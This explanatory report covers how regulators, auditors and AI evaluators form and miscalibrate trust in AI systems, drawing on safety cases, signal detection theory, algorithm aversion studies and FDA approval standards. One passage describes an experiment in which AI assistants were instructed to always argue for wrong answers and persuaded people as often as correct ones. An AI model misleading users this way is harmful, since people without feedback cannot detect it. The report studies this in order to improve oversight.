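# How safety assessors' trust in AI is formed and miscalibrated

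## What safety assessors judge, and what experiments on trust measure

A safety assessor is a regulator, auditor, certifier or outside evaluator who judges whether a system is safe enough for people to use. For most of the history of engineering, assessors dealt with machines whose designers could state in advance what each part should do. A growing share of their work now concerns learned systems, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. Examples include programs that read X-rays, chatbots and the software that steers driverless taxis. Nobody wrote down the rule by which the X-ray program tells a tumour from a shadow, so assessors can't check the program against that rule. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) points out that such systems typically come with little specification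 of any kind, which makes it hard to establish whether they deserve trust.

The assessor therefore has to judge mostly from behaviour, and may reject a useful machine by trusting it too little or approve a dangerous one by trusting it too much. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people trust machines, but these are quite different from what assessors do, so the results may not show which error assessors are prone to.

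### Who assesses, and on what evidence

A medical device regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, works mainly from a file that the manufacturer submits. The file describes what the device is for and how it performed in tests, often on patients whose diagnosis doctors already knew. Once the device is on the market, the regulator also receives reports of any malfunctions and injuries.

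Financial auditors don't assess safety, but their work is similar to a safety assessor's. An auditor gathers records and explanations from a company's managers, decides whether they support the accounts, and signs an opinion that people outside the company will rely on. Some of that evidence now comes from machine-learning systems, such as a bank's model of how many of its loans will default or the audit firm's own software for detecting unusual transactions.

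Vehicle licensing has a clearer public record. In April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that require a manufacturer to test first with a safety driver on board, then without one, before applying to run a commercial service. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the requirements as 50,000 test miles per stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, plus a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Officials review that argument and may consult outside experts, according to *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley.

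Companies must also send incident reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The California State Assembly's hearing paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists what they must now report: crashes, total miles, system failures that made a test driver take over, hard braking during testing, and every time a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away. Before these rules, the department knew about such stranded cars only from social media and the news. The department can also restrict a company's cars after approving them. Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the department barred Waymo's driverless taxis from state freeways as an "imminent hazard". Incidents in construction zones prompted the ban,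 according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The newest kind of assessor is the outside evaluator of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Such an evaluator may get access to the model to run tests on it, along with the developer's own results and documents. Several researchers want developers to supply a safety case as well, which is the same kind of document that California now demands of car makers. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. It has four parts:

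- objectives, which fix what "safe enough" means;
- arguments that the system meets them;
- evidence for each argument;
- a scope, outside which the argument no longer holds.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case whose objective is to keep the model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried, and the evidence is a set of test reports, some from outsiders who deliberately attacked the model. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company looks for flaws in it, and a board or a regulator decides. The starting presumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Critics reply that a good safety case is very hard to write or review, and that a bad one gives false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede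 that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe in them.

Most of this evidence comes from the party that wants the approval. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, another driverless taxi company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after a human driver had knocked the person into its path. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. So an assessor has to judge the people describing a system as well as the system itself, and almost no experiment on trust in AI has participants do both.

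### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers most often use the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of why people use machines badly. The review defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something.

Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system. It is how well the system actually performs in the conditions where it is used. Liebherr and colleagues define it relative to a scenario, so the same car may be trustworthy on a dry city street and untrustworthy in a freeway construction zone.

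Reliance means acting on a system's output, or on evidence about the system, whatever one says one believes. Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the act, as when an operator trusts the automation but has no time to switch it on. Lee and See therefore write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. People may also rely on a system they don't trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, and one called AI terrible at maths but used it anyway because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Eight interviews can't show how common this is, but they show that it happens. An official with a deadline and little evidence might be in a similar position.

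*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how far people's reliance on AI can differ from its trustworthiness. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The experimenters had instructed some assistants to always argue for the correct answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they went along with the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they went along with the always-right assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, and Jones and colleagues count the two as equally persuasive.

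Those two assistants differed almost as much as possible in trustworthiness, yet without feedback, how much participants relied on an assistant had no relation to how trustworthy it was. Participants tended to start with high trust and lower it only when they saw evidence of error. This is a concern for assessors, who often don't find out the correct answer. For example, a system they reject never goes into service, so nobody learns whether it would have been acceptable.

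Automation bias is the narrower failing of accepting a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes a bureaucratic version, in which an official assumes that a welfare eligibility algorithm can't err and rubber-stamps a decision that a brief check would have stopped. Lee and See's example of misplaced reliance looks similar. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Lee and See also cite paper mills where operators made the opposite error, rejecting automated controllers and putting the benefits of automation at risk.

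### What the experiments measure

Nobody can observe an expectation directly. Experimenters measure something close to it, usually in one of three ways.

One way to measure trust is to make people choose between an algorithm and a person. In the first study in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well real past applicants had done at the school. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants first saw how the model did on 15 applicants, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Each then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay on ten more applicants, at a dollar for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The choice applied to all ten forecasts.

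This measure is useful because the choice affects how much participants earn, whereas simply saying they trust a model doesn't. The model was more accurate than the participants, so choosing their own forecasts cost them money on average. But the measure doesn't show how much someone trusts the model, and Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) stress a second problem in *Algorithm appreciation*. The choice alone can't show whether someone who picks her own forecasts distrusts the model or simply thinks too well of herself.

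Logg and colleagues prefer weight of advice, the share of the distance between a first estimate and the advice that a person moves after hearing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first guesses 40, hears advice of 60 and settles on 50. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 10/20, which is 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0 and a person who adopts it outright scores 1. (If the first guess happens to equal the advice, the denominator is zero and there is nothing to compute.)

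In their opening experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only took that average. The first group gave the advice an average weight of 0.45, and the second 0.30. The advice was identical, so the difference has to come from the label, which makes this a much cleaner comparison than asking people to choose between a model and their own judgment.

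Someone who fully adopts terrible advice also scores 1, so the score doesn't measure good judgement. Whether 0.45 is too much or too little depends on how good the advice was. Here the advice was excellent (the true weight was 164 pounds), and both groups would have done better to move further towards it.

The remaining method is to ask people how much they trust a system. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. The most popular questionnaire has 12 statements, such as "the system is dependable", and was written by other researchers more than twenty years ago for older kinds of automation. Seven of the statements express trust and five express distrust. Many researchers reverse the scores for the distrust statements and average all 12 into one score. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485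 people examples of trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and found that the single score fitted the answers poorly and that trust and distrust behaved as two separate quantities.

This matters for assessors because a single average gives the same middling score to someone with no opinion and to someone who expects a system to work but still looks for the way it will fail. The second attitude is roughly what one would want in a regulator. Maggetti calls something like it "watchful trust", a phrase borrowed from research on public administration.

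Questionnaires measure trust, while choices and weight of advice measure reliance. A high score on any of them may be good or bad, depending on the system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that scored people's reliance against whether the AI was right. They conclude that ratings of trust or confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches trustworthiness, has to be measured separately.

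### Three acts that go by the name of trusting AI

A doctor who accepts a program's reading of one scan is following one output about one case, and she can often look at the scan herself.

An auditor who runs a thousand contracts through a language model and files the result is using an AI tool's output as evidence in an assessment. So is an evaluator who has one model grade another's answers. A mistake in that output harms nobody directly, but it enters a conclusion about something else, where the next reader may not be able to see it.

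Approving a system for others to use is different again. The DMV official who signs a permit has to predict how the car will behave over millions of miles that nobody has driven yet, around people who never agreed to the risk, but she need not follow any of its outputs herself. She also has to decide how confident she must be to approve it, so her decision depends on her threshold as well as on her assessment of the car. She can attach conditions to the permit or revoke it.

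Most experiments study the first act, while regulators perform the third. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers as participants, and seven used a simulated AI. The choice measure of Dietvorst and colleagues probably comes nearest to an approval, because some participants reviewed a track record and then committed to ten forecasts they had not seen. But the record covered only 15 cases, and participants risked only their own bonus of at most ten dollars. Only studies of working officials and professionals can settle whether habits seen under those conditions persist in someone who must read a safety case and answer to the public.

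## What calibrated trust is, and how to tell strictness from poor judgement

Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness, both across systems and as conditions change. Statisticians define calibration exactly for probabilities, and *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) applies that definition to AI predictions. An AI is calibrated if 70% of the statements it gives a 70% chance of being true are true, and likewise for every other percentage. In symbols, Pr(true | prediction = x) = x. The same test works for people. If a calibrated official gives each of fifty systems a 90% chance of being safe enough, about 45 of them should be.

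Passing that test isn't enough, though. Suppose that 80 of every 100 systems that reach a regulator are acceptable. An official who says "80%" about every one without opening a file passes perfectly, but those answers don't help anyone tell which systems are acceptable. Lee and See address this with resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates more capable systems from less capable ones. They also want trust to be specific, so that it attaches to particular functions of a system instead of the whole and changes when the situation changes what the system can do.

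People can rely too little on an AI even when their trust in it is well calibrated. Agarwal and colleagues asked people to judge whether statements were true and showed them an AI's probability for each one. When the AI was confident, participants would have been right more often if they had simply followed it, so they used it too little. But a comparison with an ideal reasoner showed that they gave the AI's predictions about the right weight and their own hunches too much. Earlier work that Agarwal and colleagues cite found the opposite cause, so this probably varies with the task. An official who overrules a manufacturer's test results might likewise trust the tests appropriately but give too much weight to their own judgement.

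A deeper objection is that trust can only be calibrated against a right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. She takes it, but it has no trees for shelter, and she slips in the rain and injures her head. She trusted the tool as much as it deserved on length, but length was the wrong basis for choosing a path. Benk and Sokol think calibration is useful where someone can list the options and outcomes in advance, but that researchers misapply it to problems where nobody can.

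Safety assessment is somewhere in between. A regulator can decide beforehand what counts as acceptable, as in the objectives of a safety case, and then there is a right answer even if nobody knows it yet. But a well-calibrated judgement of whether a system meets a badly chosen objective is of little use. For general-purpose AI systems, choosing the objective may well be the harder part.

### Discrimination and the approval threshold

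Once the objective is settled, an assessor may be unable to tell acceptable systems from unacceptable ones, or she may tell them apart well but set the threshold for accepting them too high or too low. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise, provides separate measures of these two errors.

After reading a file, the assessor forms an impression of how safe the system looks, which we can treat as a number. This number tends to be higher for acceptable systems than for unacceptable ones, but the two groups overlap because some bad systems test well and some good ones test badly. She picks a cut-off and approves every system above it.

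Discrimination is how far apart the two groups lie. The standard measure is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average impression that acceptable systems leave and the average that unacceptable ones leave, counted in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the assessor is guessing, and at 3 or 4 she rarely errs. The criterion is where she puts the cut-off, counted from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive criterion is strict and a negative one lenient. Both follow from the share of good systems she approves and the share of bad ones:

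d′ = z(share of good approved) − z(share of bad approved)

criterion = −½ × [z(share of good approved) + z(share of bad approved)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formulas assume that impressions of good and bad systems follow bell curves of equal width, which is convenient but only roughly true.

Researchers already apply this to people who work with AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two rates for 272 people, most of whom had help from an AI that predicted strangers' incomes with 80% accuracy. Applying the formula to the experiment by Jones and colleagues, with its always-right and always-wrong assistants, gives a d′ of about 1.2 for participants who learned the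 right answers and slightly below zero for those who didn't.

Discrimination and strictness do seem to vary separately in practice. *The Impact of Speed and Bias on the Cognitive Processes* (2017) reports both for people judging medical images. More experienced readers were much better at telling the images apart, with a d′ of 1.45 for novices, 2.22 for people with fewer than four medical training rotations, and 2.73 for those with four or more. The criterion was −0.07, −0.41 and −0.16 for the same groups, so readers did not become steadily stricter or more lenient with experience.

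Discrimination depends on the available evidence as well as on skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats the monitoring of AI systems as signal detection, requires as a precondition that the overseer can detect the relevant cues. If a company leaves the worst part of a crash out of its video, even a skilled assessor can't recover it from the file.

### Two assessors, and a third

Suppose three assessors each decide whether to approve the same 100 systems, of which 80 are acceptable and 20 are not.

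| | Good systems approved (of 80) | Bad systems approved (of 20) | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | 60 | 2 | 1.96 | 0.30 |
| Assessor B | 76 | 8 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Assessor C | 48 | 12 | 0 | −0.25 |

Assessors A and B are almost equally good at telling good systems from bad ones, but A is much stricter. A refuses 20 good systems and approves 2 bad ones, while B refuses 4 good systems and approves 8 bad ones.

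Whether A or B does better depends on how much worse a wrong approval is than a wrong refusal. If each wrong refusal counts as one unit of harm and each wrong approval as k units, A's mistakes do 20 + 2k units of harm and B's do 4 + 8k. The totals are equal when k is about 2.7. If a wrong approval is five times as bad as a wrong refusal, A does less harm (30 units against 44), but if the two errors are equally bad, B does less (12 against 22). Calling A "too strict" therefore has no meaning unless we specify k.

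Assessor C approves 60 systems, about as many as A's 62, so anyone who looks only at approval rates will find them equally strict. But C approves 60% of the good systems and 60% of the bad ones, as a biased coin would. C's weighted errors total 32 + 12k, which is worse than either of the other assessors' totals for any value of k. This is poor judgement, and telling C to be stricter or more lenient wouldn't fix it.

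### Where the threshold should be

The best approval threshold follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a system is acceptable. Let *H* be the net harm of approving a bad system and *B* the net benefit of approving a good one (no relation to assessor B). Approval brings the benefit with probability p and the harm with probability 1 − p, so it is worth it on average when

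p × *B* > (1 − p) × *H*

which rearranges to

p > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If the harm and the benefit are equal, the assessor should approve anything more likely than not to be acceptable. If the harm is four times the benefit, she should wait until she is 80% sure, or 90% sure if it is nine times the benefit. The ratio *H*/*B* is the *k* in the example above, since a wrong refusal deprives people of exactly the benefit.

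The benefit and harm of approving a system are net figures because the system will usually replace something that also does harm. In an invented example, human drivers injure 10 people over a given distance, an acceptable robotaxi would injure 4, and a bad one would injure 25. The benefit of approving an acceptable robotaxi is then 6 injuries avoided, the harm of approving a bad one is 15 extra injuries, and the threshold is 15/21, or 71%. If human drivers instead injured 16 people, the benefit would rise to 12, the harm would fall to 9, and the threshold would drop to 43%, even though the robotaxi and the evidence about it were the same.

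An assessor who compares the taxi with a world that has no accidents will find only harm on both sides, and should never approve anything. There may be other reasons to hold machines to a higher standard than people, but they need a separate argument. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) measures wrong refusals and wrong approvals against existing care. Patients lose whatever the device would have added to that care if it is wrongly refused, while a wrong approval exposes them to extra complications and deaths from the device and may cause them to miss a better treatment.

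One can also infer from an assessor's cut-off how bad she seems to consider each kind of error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best cut-off. Rewritten for approvals, the rule is to approve when the evidence is more than k × Pr(bad)/Pr(good) times as likely to come from a good system as from a bad one, where k is how many times as bad a wrong approval is as a wrong refusal. In the example, Pr(bad)/Pr(good) is 20/80, so the threshold is k/4. At assessor A's cut-off, the evidence is about 1.8 times as likely to come from a good system, so A behaves as if a wrong approval were about 7 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and approves at 88% confidence. Assessor B behaves as if the two errors were about equally bad, and approves at 52%. This assumes both assessors know that 80% of applicants are acceptable. If A wrongly believes that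 most applicants are bad, A's strictness comes from that mistaken belief and is little evidence of A's values.

The same work describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict for them. The stakes matter because A's habits might suit aircraft autopilots but be excessive for a program that sorts holiday photos.

Weak discrimination can also look like strictness or leniency. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists who look for pneumonia on X-rays. They estimate that radiologists consider a missed pneumonia worse than a false diagnosis, so less skilled radiologists sensibly diagnose pneumonia on weaker signs. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in the radiologists' decisions. A regulator who considers a wrong approval worse than a wrong refusal should refuse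 more systems when she can't interpret the evidence. If she can learn nothing from the evidence, her confidence that each system is safe stays at the 80% she started with. She should then refuse every system if her threshold for approval is above 80%, and approve every system if it is below.

An agency that refuses nearly everything may be hostile to a technology, or it may be acting reasonably because it has no usable evidence. Urging it to relax would help in the first case but do harm in the second, where the agency needs better tests. Similarly, Chan and colleagues find that policies that improve radiologists' skill do better than a uniform rule about when to diagnose.

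### What the record leaves out

The table of three assessors assumes we know how the refused systems would have turned out, but real assessors don't know this. Bad approvals usually show up eventually as crashes, injuries or complaints, but when an assessor refuses a good system, it never goes into use and no one sees that it would have worked well.

Nobody can work out assessor A's discrimination from the public record, because it shows how the approved systems turned out but not whether the refused ones were bad. A approved 62 systems, of which 2 went wrong, and refused 38. If all 38 were bad, A approved every good system and only 2 of 40 bad ones, which is close to perfect. If all 38 were good, A approved both of the bad systems and refused 38 good ones, which is worse than tossing a coin.

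Incident counts also distort comparisons between assessors. Assessor B, with eight incidents to A's two, will look worse in the press even when B does less harm overall. *Measuring the Human Contribution* warns of the same problem in exams that ask people to check an AI's work. If the examiner gives marks only for errors caught, the best strategy is to object to everything. The paper suggests mixing true but surprising statements with the false ones, and passing only people who catch the errors and leave the correct statements alone. Regulators have no obvious equivalent, because they can't test their judgement by releasing systems they think are dangerous.

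Assessors can make the decision in stages. The economist Charles Manski has proposed that drug regulators permit more use of a new treatment as the evidence for it gets stronger, and make a final decision only once there is enough. California's staged permits for driverless cars are somewhat similar. A small trial of a doubtful system provides some record of how it performs, which a flat refusal would not.

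Blame makes the gap in the record worse, because officials are blamed only for the mistakes people can see. Suppose a wrong approval is twice as bad as a wrong refusal. The right threshold is then 67%, and B's pattern of mistakes does less harm than A's (20 units against 24). But the official who signs the approval may lose her job over a visible disaster, while she will never hear about the harm a wrong refusal causes. If that makes a wrong approval feel twice as bad to her as it is for the public, her threshold rises to 80% and she will prefer to act like A. A trust questionnaire wouldn't detect this change, because her opinion of the system is the same as before.

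People have long made this argument about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the American free-market group FEE, the victims of a bad drug have names and get newspaper stories, while the people a refused drug would have saved lie in an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented policy institute, likewise blames fear of criticism for making the agency too cautious. Both groups are advocates, and they describe an incentive without measuring its effect. Regulators also face pressure to approve products, because a company knows when its product has been refused and can hire lawyers and lobbyists to complain. I expect blame to push towards strictness on balance, but this argument alone doesn't show how far.

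### Drug approval: too strict and too lenient at once

To show that a real regulator is too strict, someone has to state the harm done by each kind of error, work out the best threshold and compare it with the one in use. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) does this for drugs. By convention, a drug passes its clinical trial only if the result is so good that a useless drug would reach it by luck at most 2.5% of the time. A higher percentage would be more lenient. Isakov and colleagues calculate which percentage would do the least harm for each disease.

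Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in full in an earlier version of the paper. It has four ingredients:

- The cost of a wrong approval is the side effects of a useless drug. From national figures on harm from medical treatment, they put it at 0.07 per patient for every disease.
- The cost of a wrong refusal is that patients keep the disease, so it depends on how bad the disease is. They add up deaths and years of disability (weighted by severity) and divide by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer comes out at 0.71 and prostate cancer at 0.05.
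- The trial itself has costs, because some participants take a useless drug, or everyone else waits longer for a good one.
- Before the trial, the drug has a 50% chance of working.

They then search for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected cost. For a trial of a given size, the best pass mark is

pass mark = d′/2 + ln(k × Pr(bad)/Pr(good)) / d′

where d′ is now the distance between the results to expect from a working drug and from a useless one, and it grows with the square root of the number of patients. The first term is the midpoint between the two. The second is the criterion again, and it rises as wrong approvals get more costly. For pancreatic cancer k is only 0.07/0.71, or about 0.1, so the pass mark falls well below the midpoint. In terms of the threshold formula, it makes sense to approve a pancreatic cancer drug that has a 9% chance of working, whereas a prostate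 cancer drug needs about 58%.

In the final version of the paper, the best standard for pancreatic cancer is between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times as lenient as the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer it is between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than usual. In the 2015 version, which covers 25 leading causes of death, the 2.5% standard is too strict for 20 and too lenient for five (prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease). Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that a typical trial at the 2.5% standard would be ideal for a disease with a severity of about 0.02, milder than any of the 25. They conclude that calling a regulator too cautious or too aggressive without specifying the burden of disease is "uninformed and vacuous".

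FEE and the Mercatus Center both cite this work to support their view that the FDA is too cautious, and it does support that view for most of the diseases. But fear of blame should make a regulator too strict everywhere, and the FDA isn't too strict for every disease. The use of a single number for every disease explains this better, and Montazerhodjat and Lo note that medicine took this number from other industries, particularly manufacturing.

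The "too lenient" half of the result is less certain than it looks, however, because it depends on trial size. The best prostate cancer trial in their table has 2,414 patients in each arm, and a trial that large can use a very strict standard because it separates good drugs from bad ones so well. With a more conventional 1,345 patients per arm, their formula gives a best standard for prostate cancer of about 4%, which makes 2.5% slightly too strict. So the finding of leniency holds only if the regulator also requires bigger trials.

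The answers also depend heavily on the starting probability. Raising a pancreatic cancer drug's assumed chance of working from 50% to 60% moves the best standard from 27.9% to 51.2%, and experts could easily disagree by ten points about a new drug. The direction of the finding for pancreatic cancer seems safe to me, but I wouldn't rely on the exact figure. The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which build such starting probabilities into the analysis of a trial. *considering some anti bayesian arguments in the context of fda draft guidance* (2026) approves of how the guidance treats them, as information from before the study rather than somebody's subjective belief.

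An unnamed FDA official told Pharmalot, a news site about the drug industry, that Lo's work was "an overly simplistic analysis". The official pointed out that the agency already has an accelerated programme for life-threatening diseases, but Montazerhodjat and Lo had anticipated this objection. According to their published descriptions, the fast programmes offer quicker reviews or accept indirect measures of benefit, with no mention of a change to the statistical standard.

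A better complaint is that national disease statistics don't show what patients would choose. Chaudhuri and colleagues, three of whom worked at the FDA, used a survey that measured how much extra risk heart failure patients would accept for a longer or more active life by asking them to choose between imaginary devices. For a trial with 600 patients per arm, the best standard was 3.2%, only a little more lenient than the usual one. For riskier devices, or for patients who disliked risk more, the best standard could fall below 2.5%. Device makers, who gain from lenient standards, paid for part of the study, but the result hardly favors them.

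The method also works for things other than drugs. For driverless cars, we could use injury statistics to estimate how much harm each kind of error does. This is much harder to estimate for a frontier model, because the harms that worry people most have never happened and there is no agreed way to count the benefits. An assessor of such a model still has a threshold, even if she has never written it down, and anyone who calls it too high or too low is assuming some value of k.

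## Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

An assessor who weighs the two kinds of harm correctly can still misjudge AI by assuming that machines in general are better or worse than they are. Psychologists have found both tendencies. People show algorithm aversion when they give an algorithm less weight than a person who performs no better. They show algorithm appreciation when they give the same advice more weight if they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

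Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation rest on different comparisons, so they aren't exact opposites. To demonstrate aversion, a researcher has to know how well the algorithm and the person perform, whereas to demonstrate appreciation she only has to label the same advice as coming from an algorithm or from a person. A patient who prefers her doctor's diagnosis to that of a less accurate program isn't showing aversion, because her distrust of the program is justified. A driver who follows a navigation app instead of a passenger who often gets lost isn't showing appreciation either, because the app's directions are better.

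Algorithm appreciation may be reasonable. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average. Someone who knows only that advice came from an algorithm therefore has some reason to take it more seriously than advice from a person. Aversion is harder to defend, at least where only accuracy matters.

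### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

The admissions experiment with 361 participants was the first of five that Dietvorst and colleagues published together. In each one, people forecast real outcomes less accurately than a model that used the same data. In four, including the admissions experiment, participants saw the model's results, the human's, both or neither before they chose between the model and the human.

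| Participants | What they forecast | Choice | Drop in share choosing the model after seeing both sets of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 361 | Business school students' success | Model or oneself | About 40 points |
| 206 | Business school students' success | Model or oneself | None measured (everyone saw both) |
| 410 | US states' ranks by airline passengers | Model or oneself | About 13 points |
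| 1,036 | US states' ranks by airline passengers | Model or oneself | About 15 points |
| 354 | Business school students' success | Model or another participant | About 23 points |

The last column compares people who saw both sets of results with people who hadn't seen the model's results. The figures follow from the published test statistics, assuming that between 30% and 70% of participants chose the model overall, and each could be off by a few points.

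People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the business school task, and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better. Even those who did chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline study the difference could easily have been due to chance. Seeing the human's larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

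The 206-person study varied the rule for paying participants. Participants were least likely to pick the model when they earned a dollar for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, which is an easy target. That rule raised their confidence in themselves but left their confidence in the model about the same.

It would be natural to conclude that people who saw the model err came to trust it too little. But Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants in the 361-person study what share of forecasts would fall within five percentiles of the truth, and the answers tell a different story:

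| | Saw neither | Saw own results | Saw model's results | Saw both | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forecasts | 47% | 48% | 28% | 37% | 18% |
| One's own forecasts | 37% | 27% | 33% | 32% | 14% |

(The actual shares follow from the $1.78 and $1.38 that the two sets of forecasts would have earned on average, at a dollar per hit over ten forecasts.)

People who had seen no results overestimated the model by 29 percentage points, while people who had seen only the model's results overestimated it by 10. Their trust in the model was better calibrated, but they had barely corrected their estimates of their own performance, which also affect the choice between model and human. They now wrongly expected to beat the model. People who saw both sets of results still rated the model a little higher than themselves, yet across the studies those who had seen the model perform usually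 bet on the human. Most people who were equally confident in the two also chose the human.

An assessor who thinks less of a system after reading its test results may well be judging it more accurately. She goes wrong if her opinion of the alternative, such as human drivers, doesn't fall as far as it should.

### Why people give up on a better algorithm

Dietvorst and colleagues found evidence against an old explanation of algorithm aversion, that people expect algorithms to make mistakes but believe a human could get everything right. In the larger airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. Both were large overestimates, as the real figures were 6 and 2. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, fewer chose it if they had seen its results (55%) than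 if they hadn't (63%).

People may also see a machine's mistakes as permanent. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and the model as better at weighing information consistently. If a forecaster can learn, a past error is weaker evidence of future errors. This explanation seems plausible, but Dietvorst and colleagues collected the ratings only for exploratory purposes and did not test whether these beliefs drive people's choices.

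Dietvorst later proposed a third cause with Soaham Bharti. According to an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where both worked, their experiments show "diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error", meaning that people feel a larger difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 than between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

Diminishing sensitivity to error, where each extra unit of error feels less bad than the last, would favour human forecasters. Suppose, for illustration, that how bad an error feels is the square root of its size. Each error from an algorithm that is always off by 4 then feels like √4, or 2. For a person who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half, the average is (√0 + √10)/2, or about 1.6. The person therefore seems the better forecaster despite a larger average error (5 against 4). Anyone with diminishing sensitivity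 will accept some loss of average accuracy for a better chance of a nearly perfect forecast.

Dietvorst and Bharti found that people preferred the more variable of two models with the same average performance. Both options were models, so this shows a preference for long shots rather than an aversion to algorithms. In other experiments, people became more likely to choose their own predictions over an algorithm's as outcomes got harder to predict, even though the algorithm always used the best possible strategy. They thought their own predictions were more likely to be perfect. People in the airline study believed the opposite, so the hope of a perfect forecast probably explains aversion in only some tasks.

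Diminishing sensitivity to error is poorly suited to safety work, because physical harm often grows faster than the error that causes it. A car that stops two metres too late may do far more than twice the damage of one that stops one metre too late. If harm grows with the square of the error, the steady algorithm in the example causes 16 units of harm per forecast, compared with 50 for the erratic person.

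### Letting people change the answer

If people dislike being stuck with a machine's mistakes, letting them adjust its output should make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by asking 288 people to forecast high school students' percentiles on a maths test. All of them read that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In the airline task, with 1,040 people, allowing adjustments of up to five ranks raised the share choosing the model from 47% to 75%.

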